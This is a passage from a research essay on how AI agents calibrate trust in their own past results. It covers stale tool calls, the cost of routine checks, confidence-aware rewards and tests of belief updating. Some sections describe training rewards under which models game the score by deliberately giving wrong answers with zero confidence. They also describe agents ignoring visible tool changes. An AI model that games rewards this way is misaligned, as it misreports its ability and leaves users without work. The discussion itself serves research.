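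Success depended mostly on whether the agent read the result back. Among runs that made the old call when the tool definition or the documentation showed the change, 94 of the 97 that read the result back succeeded, and 183 of the 184 that didn't failed. Qwen3.8-Flash always read the result back and nearly always recovered, while MiniMax-M3 almost never did either. The six models include no flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the size of the effect in the strongest agents is unknown.

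### More experience and other forms of memory

More successes made the problem worse. Agents' success rate after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Over the same range, the share of runs in which they searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

The problem also appeared when agents stored their experience elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested this with final tasks that required information from the earlier task, such as who belonged to "my review panel".

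| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Outdated | Searched documentation when outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% |
| Memory file written by the agent | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| Entries retrieved from that file | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% | 27% |

Agents nearly always carried over the right content, such as the right participants, but often used the old field or value. Notes did less harm than the full conversation, perhaps because they contain less of the old call.

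### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues then tried to get agents with outdated experience to start checking again. Agents with valid experience made about three model calls per task.

| Documentation | Remedy | Success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Complete | Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| Complete | Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 |
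| Complete | Same instruction inside the request | 99% | 3.7 |
| Complete | Documentation inside the request | 99% | 2.9 |
| Complete | Tool returns what it stored | 79% | 4.6 |
| Complete | Instruction to read back the result | 91% | 6.5 |
| Incomplete | None | 23% | 4.8 |
| Incomplete | Instruction in the request to read the documentation | 25% | 5.1 |
| Incomplete | Instruction to read back the result | 69% | 10.6 |

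The standing instruction probably backfired because agents followed it in the earlier task, which put the old documentation into their context, and then ignored the instruction in the final task. Reading the documentation also can't help if it doesn't contain the answer. Reading back the result works in both settings, but takes more than twice as many calls as a task with valid experience.

Many studies of agent memory use histories that the researchers wrote, and these can hide how much outdated experience lowers success. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result, agents succeeded in 88% of final tasks after a change. The agents had copied the check, and 84% read back their own result, compared with 30% when they had done the earlier task themselves. Outdated experience then lowered success by 11 points instead of 54. When the researchers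 removed the check from the written history, success fell to 58%.

### Copying a call or deciding not to check

An agent may check less after it has succeeded because it copies text that worked, or because it infers from its experience that a check would tell it nothing new.

Copying explains what the agents wrote well. When only the documentation described the fields, experienced agents used the earlier start-time format in every run, while agents without experience happened to use it in 77% of runs. Experienced agents also copied the read-back step, which fits this explanation. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) had already found that agents tend to reproduce the outputs of similar stored tasks, including any errors in them.

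Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for copying inside models by measuring attention, which governs how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next. As a model wrote a response, it gave unusual weight to text at the same position in its earlier responses. Periodically clearing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. The models were small and older. Clearing a long history can also help for other reasons, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

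Copying doesn't explain why agents searched less under the standing instruction. These agents searched the documentation in 98% of the earlier tasks, so they had searches to copy, but they searched in only 4% of the final tasks. Some gave a reason. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search." The model seems to have inferred that another search was unnecessary, although its stated reason may not be what caused its decision.

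If the agents did infer this, they responded poorly to evidence against it. A notice that the service had been updated raised searches only from 4% to 7%. In one run, the agent noticed that the tool definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

Agents sometimes keep to a routine even after it visibly fails. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of equivalent tools and changed which group was reliable without notice. Calls to the wrong tools failed openly. When the reliable group changed a second time, to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%, compared with 98% and 80% without that change. Ye then told the models to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure. On changes to a new group, this instruction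 cut the share of turns in which GPT-5.5 missed the working tools from 18% to zero, but cut Gemini's share only from 61% to 52%.

The evidence so far suggests that agents copy the earlier call and also judge that they needn't look it up again. Xu and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism. They also discarded earlier tasks that failed, so their experiment can't separate the effect of success from the effect of having a similar call in the context. Gumaan's small models repeated calls even after an error message, which suggests that copying may not require success.

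Agents still do some kinds of checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents working at a command line tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time. Many errors remained, and the agents repaired only about half of those they correctly detected. An agent may therefore habitually test its finished work without checking whether its tools still behave as they did before.

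### Early success and a stable world

People can also be slow to react to losses after early success. In *Confidence Freeze*, Zhang and He (2026) gave 99 people ten practice rounds, in which one group won 90% of the time and the other 60%. Both groups then played 50 rounds, choosing each time between an option that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30%. The odds swapped four times during those rounds.

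After the first swap, the group with more early success took an average of 3.2 losses in a row before switching, compared with 1.8 in the other group. People in the first group often kept choosing the losing option even after their stated confidence had dropped. Zhang and He call this a confidence freeze. In later experiments, showing people their past outcomes cut the average run of losses to 2.1, and prompting them to pause and reflect cut it from 3.4 to 2.3.

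The paper may be unreliable because its abstract gives 6.2 losses but its results section gives 3.2. Several statistics are also still unfilled placeholders, including some from the check that the two groups started out alike.

Zhang and He suggest that early success makes the environment seem stable. If the odds rarely change, a loss is probably bad luck, and reacting slowly is correct. But this can't fully justify what the successful group did. Someone who expects to win nine times in ten should find each loss more surprising than someone who expects to win six times in ten, and should therefore treat it as stronger evidence of a swap.

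Bleser, Fink and colleagues (2026) tested the belief in stability more directly in *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*. They had 32 people predict where a target would appear from a tone that was right 70% of the time. In some blocks, the link between tone and location reversed halfway through. Before each block, the researchers told people, sometimes falsely, whether the link would change. People who wrongly believed it was stable learned more slowly, while those who wrongly expected a change made more erratic and less accurate predictions. The false information had no significant effect when people only had to respond after the target appeared.

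Research on people who supervise machines makes a similar distinction. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable, but monitoring it less counts as complacency only if they check less often than is appropriate and this causes failures.

A streak of successes is evidence that nothing has changed only if a change would have ended the streak. The calendar returned the same acceptance message for correct and incorrect calls, so even a thousand acceptances would be no evidence that the field was still called "attendees". An agent could get that evidence by reading back twenty events and finding them correct.

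### When a routine check is worth its cost

Anand and Singh's condition for paying for a better check also covers a routine one, with the chance of a change in place of the chance of an error. If a missed change costs L, and a check costs c and prevents a share d of such losses, a single decision justifies a check when the chance of a change since the last one is above

c / (d × L).

In *Experience Rot*, telling agents in the request to read the documentation raised their success rate after a change by 54 percentage points. When nothing had changed, the instruction added 0.63 model calls per task. If a failed task is as bad as 100 extra calls, the instruction is worth including when the chance of a change exceeds 0.63 / (0.54 × 100), or 1.2%. If a failure is only as bad as ten extra calls, the threshold is 12%. A tool that returns what it stored is a better option, because agents with valid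 experience needed no extra calls.

Skipping a search can be sensible when tools rarely change, and the agents had no way to know how often Xu and colleagues would change them. But this doesn't excuse agents that ignored a tool definition already in their context, since reading it required no extra call.

Silent changes occur in practice. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Of the servers with more than one version, 40.6% had kept an identifier but changed what it meant or where it led. This figure isn't the chance of a change between two calls, which an agent would need for the formula.

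The loss can be large. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request that creates a GitHub repository without specifying who can see it. Version 1.4 of the GitHub server makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If the operator rolled the server back, an agent that relied on the newer default could publish private code.

A missed change can also spoil every later use of a tool until the next check. Suppose the invoice agent enters payments through a tool that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing before each invoice. Reading back a payment costs €0.50 and always reveals a change in time to correct that payment, while each payment entered wrongly costs €40. The single-decision rule gives a threshold of 1.25%, which the agent would reach after 13 invoices. If it instead checks every nth invoice, and h is the chance of a change before each one, the average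 cost per invoice is about

c/n + h × L × (n − 1)/2.

| Agent checks | Cost of checks per invoice | Cost of wrong payments per invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice | €0.50 | €0 | €0.50 |
| Every 5th | €0.10 | €0.08 | €0.18 |
| Every 10th | €0.05 | €0.18 | €0.23 |
| Every 25th | €0.02 | €0.48 | €0.50 |

The best interval is about √(2c / (h × L)), which here is five invoices. The agent should double it only if the chance of a change falls to a quarter of its current value. If the estimate of 1 in 1,000 carries as much weight as 1,000 past invoices, a drop that large takes another 3,000 invoices without a change, and twenty clean invoices make almost no difference. If the estimate carries the weight of only twenty invoices, twenty more clean ones halve it and lengthen the interval to seven. Success can justify checking less often, but an agent with many invoices ahead should not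 stop checking altogether. It should also check immediately after an announced update, for the same reason that a known changepoint outweighs a long record.

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on an agent that received 26 notes about a simulated world, all true at the start. Over 2,000 steps, paths closed and prices changed without warning. Each recheck used actions that could have gone to the agent's tasks, although the agent also learned about anything its work touched without using extra actions. The system estimated the chance that each note was out of date and rechecked a note only if the expected value of doing so was high enough.

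When the agent could spend at most 12 actions per 100 steps on rechecks, it succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps, compared with 61.9% when it rechecked eagerly and 51.1% when it never rechecked. Without a limit, the system spent 11.0% of its steps on rechecks. Eager rechecking without a limit used 70.7% of steps and still did 4.5 points worse than the system with a limit. Good estimates mattered most, since replacing them with uncalibrated ones lowered success by 13 points.

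Wang and colleagues note that two rechecks may each be useless alone but useful together, when only their combined results would change the decision. An agent that evaluates rechecks one at a time would run neither.

### Outdated rules that agents inherit

Agents also have to choose which notes to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note reported that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and should not be used again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn this rule, and an agent that looked up the source would see the correction. Each agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made the discount tempting.

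In the first two runs of the experiment, agents looked up the rule's source 20% and 23% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the warning and prohibition from the same note, they looked it up 67% and 73% of the time. When the rule was out of date, agents still followed it in about three-quarters of cases. Showing them the source, which used one of the two lookups, raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150. The result held to varying degrees across sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

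These agents had no earlier calls of their own to copy, so a note that sounds settled can be enough to discourage checking. Nakayashiki does not identify the cause. The agents gave the rule low priority when they had few lookups, but they didn't avoid it altogether.

| Lookups allowed | Agents that checked the rule | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
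| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents did better when one sentence told them to first check any note that states a limit on an option they are considering. In a set with three such notes, this instruction raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. Dates showing which notes had newer source records did not measurably help.

The sentence directs the agent to check notes that could change its decision, in line with the break-even rule. But in this test the outdated rule was always about the tempting option. With the same instruction, an agent could check rules that are still in force and miss a different kind of outdated note, such as a note that the payment tool takes amounts in euros.

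## How to train self-trust that follows the evidence

Better instructions fixed some of the failures described so far, such as skipped checks, but someone has to foresee each failure and write the instruction. Training could change the agent's habits directly. Most research on training confidence deals with one answer at a time, and only a few projects study how confidence should change as an agent's track record grows.

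### Why rewarding correct answers can breed overconfidence

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) points out that this reward encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. A guess can never score less than an admission of ignorance. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the invoice agent would get the same reward for entering €4,310 with 99% confidence as with 60%.

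Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a second cause in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. A model can earn the highest possible reward by putting all its probability on a single correct solution to each training problem. Its outputs therefore become more certain, and the certainty carries over to similar problems it gets wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B on math this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

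This made the model more overconfident by one measure and less by another. When confidence was calculated from token probabilities, the error in the overconfident direction rose from 0.312 to 0.362. With stated confidence, it fell from 0.426 to 0.363, because the model was also right more often. But the AUROC of the stated confidence dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, which made it almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

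### A reward for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward that also depends on stated confidence. If c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)².

The second term is the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence. Suppose the agent's total of €4,310 has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
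|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the agent earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term grows with p, so the agent should also enter the total that is more likely to be right. Entering a total with a 40% chance of being right would earn at most 0.16 on average.

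Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, an agent with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average if it stated 60% confidence, but it could lose nothing by entering an absurd total and stating 0% confidence.

### Penalties that reward giving up

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards a model can't exploit in this way. They consider any pair of reward functions, f(c) for right answers and g(c) for wrong ones, where c is the model's stated confidence, and set three conditions. As c rises, f must rise and g must fall. The model must earn the most on average when it states its confidence honestly. And when it does, its average reward must rise with its chance of being right.

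A heavier penalty for miscalibration can violate the third condition. If the squared error counts double, an honest answer scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question with a 30% chance of success, the model would score −0.12 on average if it tried, but 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions with some of the source material removed, and its accuracy followed this logic.

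| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy also fell to almost zero on one set of math problems but barely changed on another, so the loss of accuracy is hard to predict. A developer who raises the penalty to reduce overconfidence might get an agent that gives up on difficult invoices.

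Calibration scores can hide this failure. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a logarithmic penalty led the model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.00, but its accuracy was also zero. With a squared-error penalty instead, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

Some rewards that satisfy all three conditions still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of them gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% instead lowers the average reward by 0.077, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. With squared error, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04. A reward like this might suit an agent that could override a good tool. In most of the tests by Tan and colleagues, models trained with such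 rewards were less overconfident. But on one set of math problems, the reward described here cut accuracy on the easiest questions from 53% to 33%.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more likely raises the model's average confidence, while calibration training lowers it. They prove that, under these assumptions, the two updates point in partly opposite directions.

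Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), separates the updates. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only how it writes the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it writes the confidence. The target for confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. The share is a steadier signal than a single result.

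| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

These are averages over five sets of math problems. On one of them, the 2024 AIME competition, the squared-error reward lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports less of a conflict in experiments that also trained Qwen3-8B on math. Accuracy was 65.3% with the squared-error reward and 64.2% with a reward for correctness alone. DCPO was slightly better calibrated than the squared-error reward on math (0.122 compared with 0.145, where lower is better) and slightly worse on other subjects (0.324 compared with 0.312). The conflict therefore seems to depend on how developers run the training, and the average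 loss of accuracy is small.

DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. It penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and target, and Tan and colleagues note that this penalty isn't always lowest when a model reports its confidence honestly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, and the target is an equal blend of that rate and whether the answer is right. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets the lowest average penalty by always stating 80% confidence, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

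### Confidence habits that survive training

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Wang and colleagues examined three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. They also proved that the update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 30% confidence once in a thousand answers, training can hardly make it do so more often, even if that value would score well.

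The habit persisted after training with the squared-error reward. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to state the full range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence, the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then trained the model to state these targets, using equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learned reasoning only from right ones.

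| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Accuracy on other subjects | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination with all five training methods that Wang and colleagues tried. The practice stage wasn't enough alone. The training data covered only math, and on other subjects this stage lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612 until reinforcement learning followed. Even the full method left a large error on those subjects.

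### From single answers to a record

All these methods score a model's confidence in a single answer, with no history of earlier results. A model could do well on them and still ignore its record. Suppose the invoice agent gets 95% of totals right at one firm and 75% at another, and handles the same number of invoices for each. If it always states 85% confidence, its overall ECE is zero, even though it is ten points off at both firms.

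The squared-error reward gives the agent little incentive to use its record. Ignoring the record lowers the expected reward by (c − p)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and p is its actual chance of being right. That is 0.01 per answer, when the average reward is about 0.73. If the agent's reliability were 95% at one firm and 35% at the other, the reduction would be 0.09. The incentive is strong only if the agent's reliability varies widely during training.

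*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes ECE@T, a metric that tracks confidence through a conversation by calculating ECE only from answers at turn T. If a model always states 80% and is right 90% of the time at the first turn and 70% at the second, the ordinary ECE across both turns is zero, while ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.10.

Researchers asked models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 at the second. The researchers' method, MTCal, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal states. The network is trained to match the actual accuracy of answers with similar confidence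 at the same turn. MTCal lowered the two errors to 0.050 and 0.023, and kept the error at both turns below 0.10 for all three models on all three sets of questions. A companion method, ConfChat, uses these estimates while the model writes its answer, which kept accuracy more stable under pressure.

The turns in this experiment contain a user's pressure on a single question, not results from earlier tasks. MTCal also groups answers by turn, so an agent with twenty successes and an agent with twenty failures would be in the same group at turn 21. To train self-trust that follows an agent's record, a developer would have to group answers by the agent's results so far.

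When a tool's answer conflicts with the agent's own, the agent also needs a probability for the tool's answer. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers with a confidence for each, applying the squared-error reward to every one. An agent trained like this might write "€4,310, 60%; €4,130, 30%" before reading the ledger, so it would already have given the ledger's total, its second choice, a probability of 30%. On medical diagnosis, lists contained an average of 0.77 correct answers per case, compared with 0.65 for repeated single answers. But the first answer on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer.

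### Estimating trust before seeing the current answers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to use other agents' track records. A model saw two peers' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to a new one. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, models often did well, which suggested that they had learned whom to trust.

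At test time, Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect history was wrong. A model that relied on history should have done much worse. Qwen 2.5 3B, which could also read the peers' reasoning, slipped from 86.5% to 81.1% on math and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming, so it had mostly been judging the current answers and ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7% on math and 32.4% on programming.

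One remedy splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and describes how reliable each peer is. In the second, it receives that description and the new answers, without the original history. Training can also reward the model for naming the more reliable peer in the first stage.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 3B | Math, peers' answers only | Math, with reasoning | Programming, answers only | Programming, with reasoning |
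|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Two stages | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, plus reward for naming the better peer | 81.1% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

The extra reward helped only when the stages were separate. When Zhou and colleagues added it to one-stage training, accuracy in the answers-only math setting fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to guess which peer was reliable from clues in the current round. This is close to what Christensen's Independence principle forbids, since the model was judging its peers' reliability by the answers in dispute. The two-stage method prevents this by hiding those answers.

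Larger models often benefited without training. When three of four peers gave deceptive answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 84.4% without the history to 97.8% with the two-stage method. Its accuracy fell by more than 40 points in the swap test, which shows that it was using the history and could be badly misled when a reliable peer went wrong. The main test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

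The two-stage structure would probably carry over to an agent's own history. The agent could first read its own past results and the ledger's, write down both counts, and then look at the two totals for the new invoice. This fits the coin-toss experiments, in which models weighted old evidence about correctly after writing out the counts.

The training would need two changes. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the history lists the peers' answers without saying which were right, so the model has to judge them from its own knowledge. An agent that judged its own past answers this way would be bootstrapping, using its own reasoning to confirm that its reasoning is reliable, so the history would have to include outside verdicts. The reward for naming the better peer also teaches the model only to rank sources. An agent that is right 95% of the time needs probabilities to weigh its answer against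 a ledger that is right 97% of the time, and a developer could score those probabilities by their squared error against results confirmed later.

Another approach is to have the model imitate an ideal observer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) trained models to recommend flights to a simulated user whose preferences they had to infer over several rounds. Some models learned from a program that always knew the right flight, and others from one that applied Bayes' rule to the user's earlier choices and so made reasonable mistakes in the early rounds. The second group learned better, and the skill carried over to hotels and online shopping. The same method could teach a model to estimate its own reliability, using demonstrations that state the beta-binomial estimate after each result, but judging oneself is a different task from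 inferring a user's preferences.

### Keeping the record outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have other software keep the record. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for individual actions. Before an agent acts, a second model, the critic, estimates the chance that the action will advance the task. After the run, a model reads the whole transcript five times and labels each action productive or unproductive by majority vote. The software stores the label with the action, its setting, the feedback and the critic's estimate. For each new action, the critic sees the two most similar productive actions and the two most similar unproductive ones.

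On a web-browsing benchmark, with GPT-5.4 in all the roles, the bank improved both calibration and discrimination.

| What the critic sees | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No bank | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| Similar productive actions only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| Random stored actions of both kinds | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Similar actions of both kinds | 0.176 | 0.704 |

When its bank held only past successes, the critic was clearly less well calibrated than when the bank held both successes and failures, and it separated good actions from bad ones no better than it did with no bank. An agent's notes should therefore include its failures.

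A model assigns the labels in hindsight, so they aren't confirmed successes. To see how much this mattered, Zeng and colleagues also filled the bank with labels from the benchmark's own answers. The hindsight labels achieved 95% of the improvement in ECE that those labels produced on the web benchmark, but only 61% on a benchmark of phone apps. Hindsight is probably more useful than an agent's immediate approval of its own work because later steps often reveal whether an action helped.

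The bank doesn't measure reliability directly. The critic always sees two actions of each kind, so it can't tell from them whether such actions usually succeed. Only 19.4% of actions were productive by the benchmark's strict rules, so part of the gain may come from failures that lower all of an overconfident critic's estimates.

A trajectory-level calibrator, which estimates the chance of success from an agent's whole run, is simpler still. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues summarize each run in 48 numbers, such as how the agent's token probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step and how many steps it took. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of success. It gave more stable results than neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs.

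On SimpleQA's factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.655 for stated confidence to 0.752 for the calibrator. On the much harder HLE, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The calibrator had mainly learned that success on HLE is rare, which is useful but helps little in choosing which answers to trust. The method also requires access to token probabilities, and none of its 48 inputs describes the results of earlier tasks. A developer could add the counts of confirmed successes and failures.

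An outside record survives when the context is summarized, and the agent can't rewrite it. But it only helps estimate reliability. The surrounding software or the model still has to use that estimate to handle a conflict or decide when to check. The software can apply the odds rule itself, or it can pass the estimate to the model, which may give it too little weight.

### A proposed training set

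An untested design that combines these findings would train an agent on many episodes of checkable work, such as invoices with known totals.

| Part of the episode | What the developer varies | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reliability | Scan quality, language and length of invoices | To read its reliability from its record |
| The tool's reliability | Share of wrong entries, set independently of the agent's reliability | To compare two records |
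| Entries in the record | Confirmed results, self-graded results and missing results | To count only informative entries |
| Changes during the episode | Worse scans or an outdated ledger from a random step onward, sometimes with a notice | To discount old results and check again |

The developer should randomize the working conditions, let the agent work, and record the actual verdicts. If the developer handed out successes at random, the record would predict nothing, and the agent would correctly learn to ignore it. The length of the record should vary independently of its content, so that the agent doesn't learn to become more confident just because the context is longer.

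Reliability should also vary widely. If it is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, an agent that ignores its record loses about 0.021 per answer under the squared-error reward. If it is spread evenly between 90% and 100%, the agent loses only 0.0008, a 25th as much.

The scoring should treat the three parts of self-trust separately. The agent would state a total and its confidence in that total before seeing the ledger, then give a final total and confidence afterward. Each answer's score would be its correctness minus the squared error of its confidence, because scoring only the confidence in the first total would reward the agent for giving a deliberately wrong total and reporting low confidence in it. The agent would lose a few points for each lookup and more for a wrong final total, so it would have to learn when checking is worthwhile.

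Training could begin with demonstrations in which the agent states the confidence given by Bayes' rule, with confidence levels spread evenly over the whole range as in CalibSFT. Reinforcement learning could follow. The developer would have to collect new records as the model improved, since old ones would describe a less reliable agent. In the DCPO experiments, training confidence on outputs that the current model hadn't produced raised the expected calibration error from 0.128 to 0.223 and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

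The main uncertainty is whether the skill would transfer to other kinds of work. After CalibSFT and reinforcement learning on math, calibration error was still about twice as large on other subjects as on math. An agent that learned to base its self-trust on its record when working on invoices might not do so when repairing software.

### What developers ask of a confident model

OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The squared-error reward produces the same order. If confidence is 100% for a confident answer, 50% for a hedged answer and zero for no answer, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1.

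In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. It also suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more skeptical of unreliable websites. In effect, Claude should start with high trust in good tools and let evidence overturn that trust.

Under the constitution, confidence in its reasoning also doesn't entitle Claude to undermine human oversight, partly because people who don't have the same evidence still need to be able to trust Claude. By that principle, an invoice agent with an excellent record could tell the firm that the ledger is probably wrong, but it shouldn't bypass a rule that a person must approve the correction.

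## How to test self-trust over a long episode

A developer who trains an agent this way then has to test whether its self-trust follows the evidence. Stable self-trust changes by about the right amount when the agent's record is informative and otherwise stays the same. Constant confidence is not the goal, since an agent that is still 90% confident after twenty failures is ignoring its record.

### Measuring the right amount

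By the odds rule, the odds in favor of the agent's answer in a conflict are A/T, where A and T are the agent's and the tool's own odds of being right. If a record changes A₀ to A₁ and T₀ to T₁, the logarithm of those odds should shift by

log(A₁/A₀) − log(T₁/T₀).

If the invoice agent starts with an estimate of 0.90, weighted as ten cases, twenty confirmed successes raise its odds from 9:1 to 29:1, a shift of 1.17 in natural log-odds. Measuring the shift in log-odds also removes most of the effect of the particular invoice. For example, a clear scan might double the agent's odds, but if it doubles them both with and without the record of successes, the shift stays the same.

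A tester can give the agent various records, compare each result with the same agent's result without a record, and fit a line:

observed shift = α + β × correct shift.

Self-trust is stable if α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. An agent whose confidence never changes has a β of 0, so it fails this test.

The correct shift depends on the prior. If the starting estimate were worth 100 cases, the shift would be 0.20 instead of 1.17, so a tester who didn't specify the prior could defend almost any modest rise. The agent's instructions should therefore state the starting estimate and how many cases it is worth.

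Researchers have made similar comparisons for other beliefs. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight models' predictions over 100 coin flips with the beta-binomial estimate. Smaller models often updated too little, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), every model updated less than Bayes' rule requires. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that for Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games, the slope of observed against correct updates started near 1 and later fell below it. A test that ends early could miss such a decline.

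*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses two statistics that need no stated prior. One is the total movement in a model's beliefs minus the drop in its uncertainty. The other is the slope of belief changes against the beliefs that preceded them. Both average zero for a Bayesian, who can't predict the direction of the next update. Extra movement and a negative slope indicate overreaction, and the opposite signs indicate entrenchment. These statistics work only if results arise naturally, because even a perfect reasoner's confidence rises predictably if a tester arranges twenty successes in a row.

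### A benchmark with computable best actions

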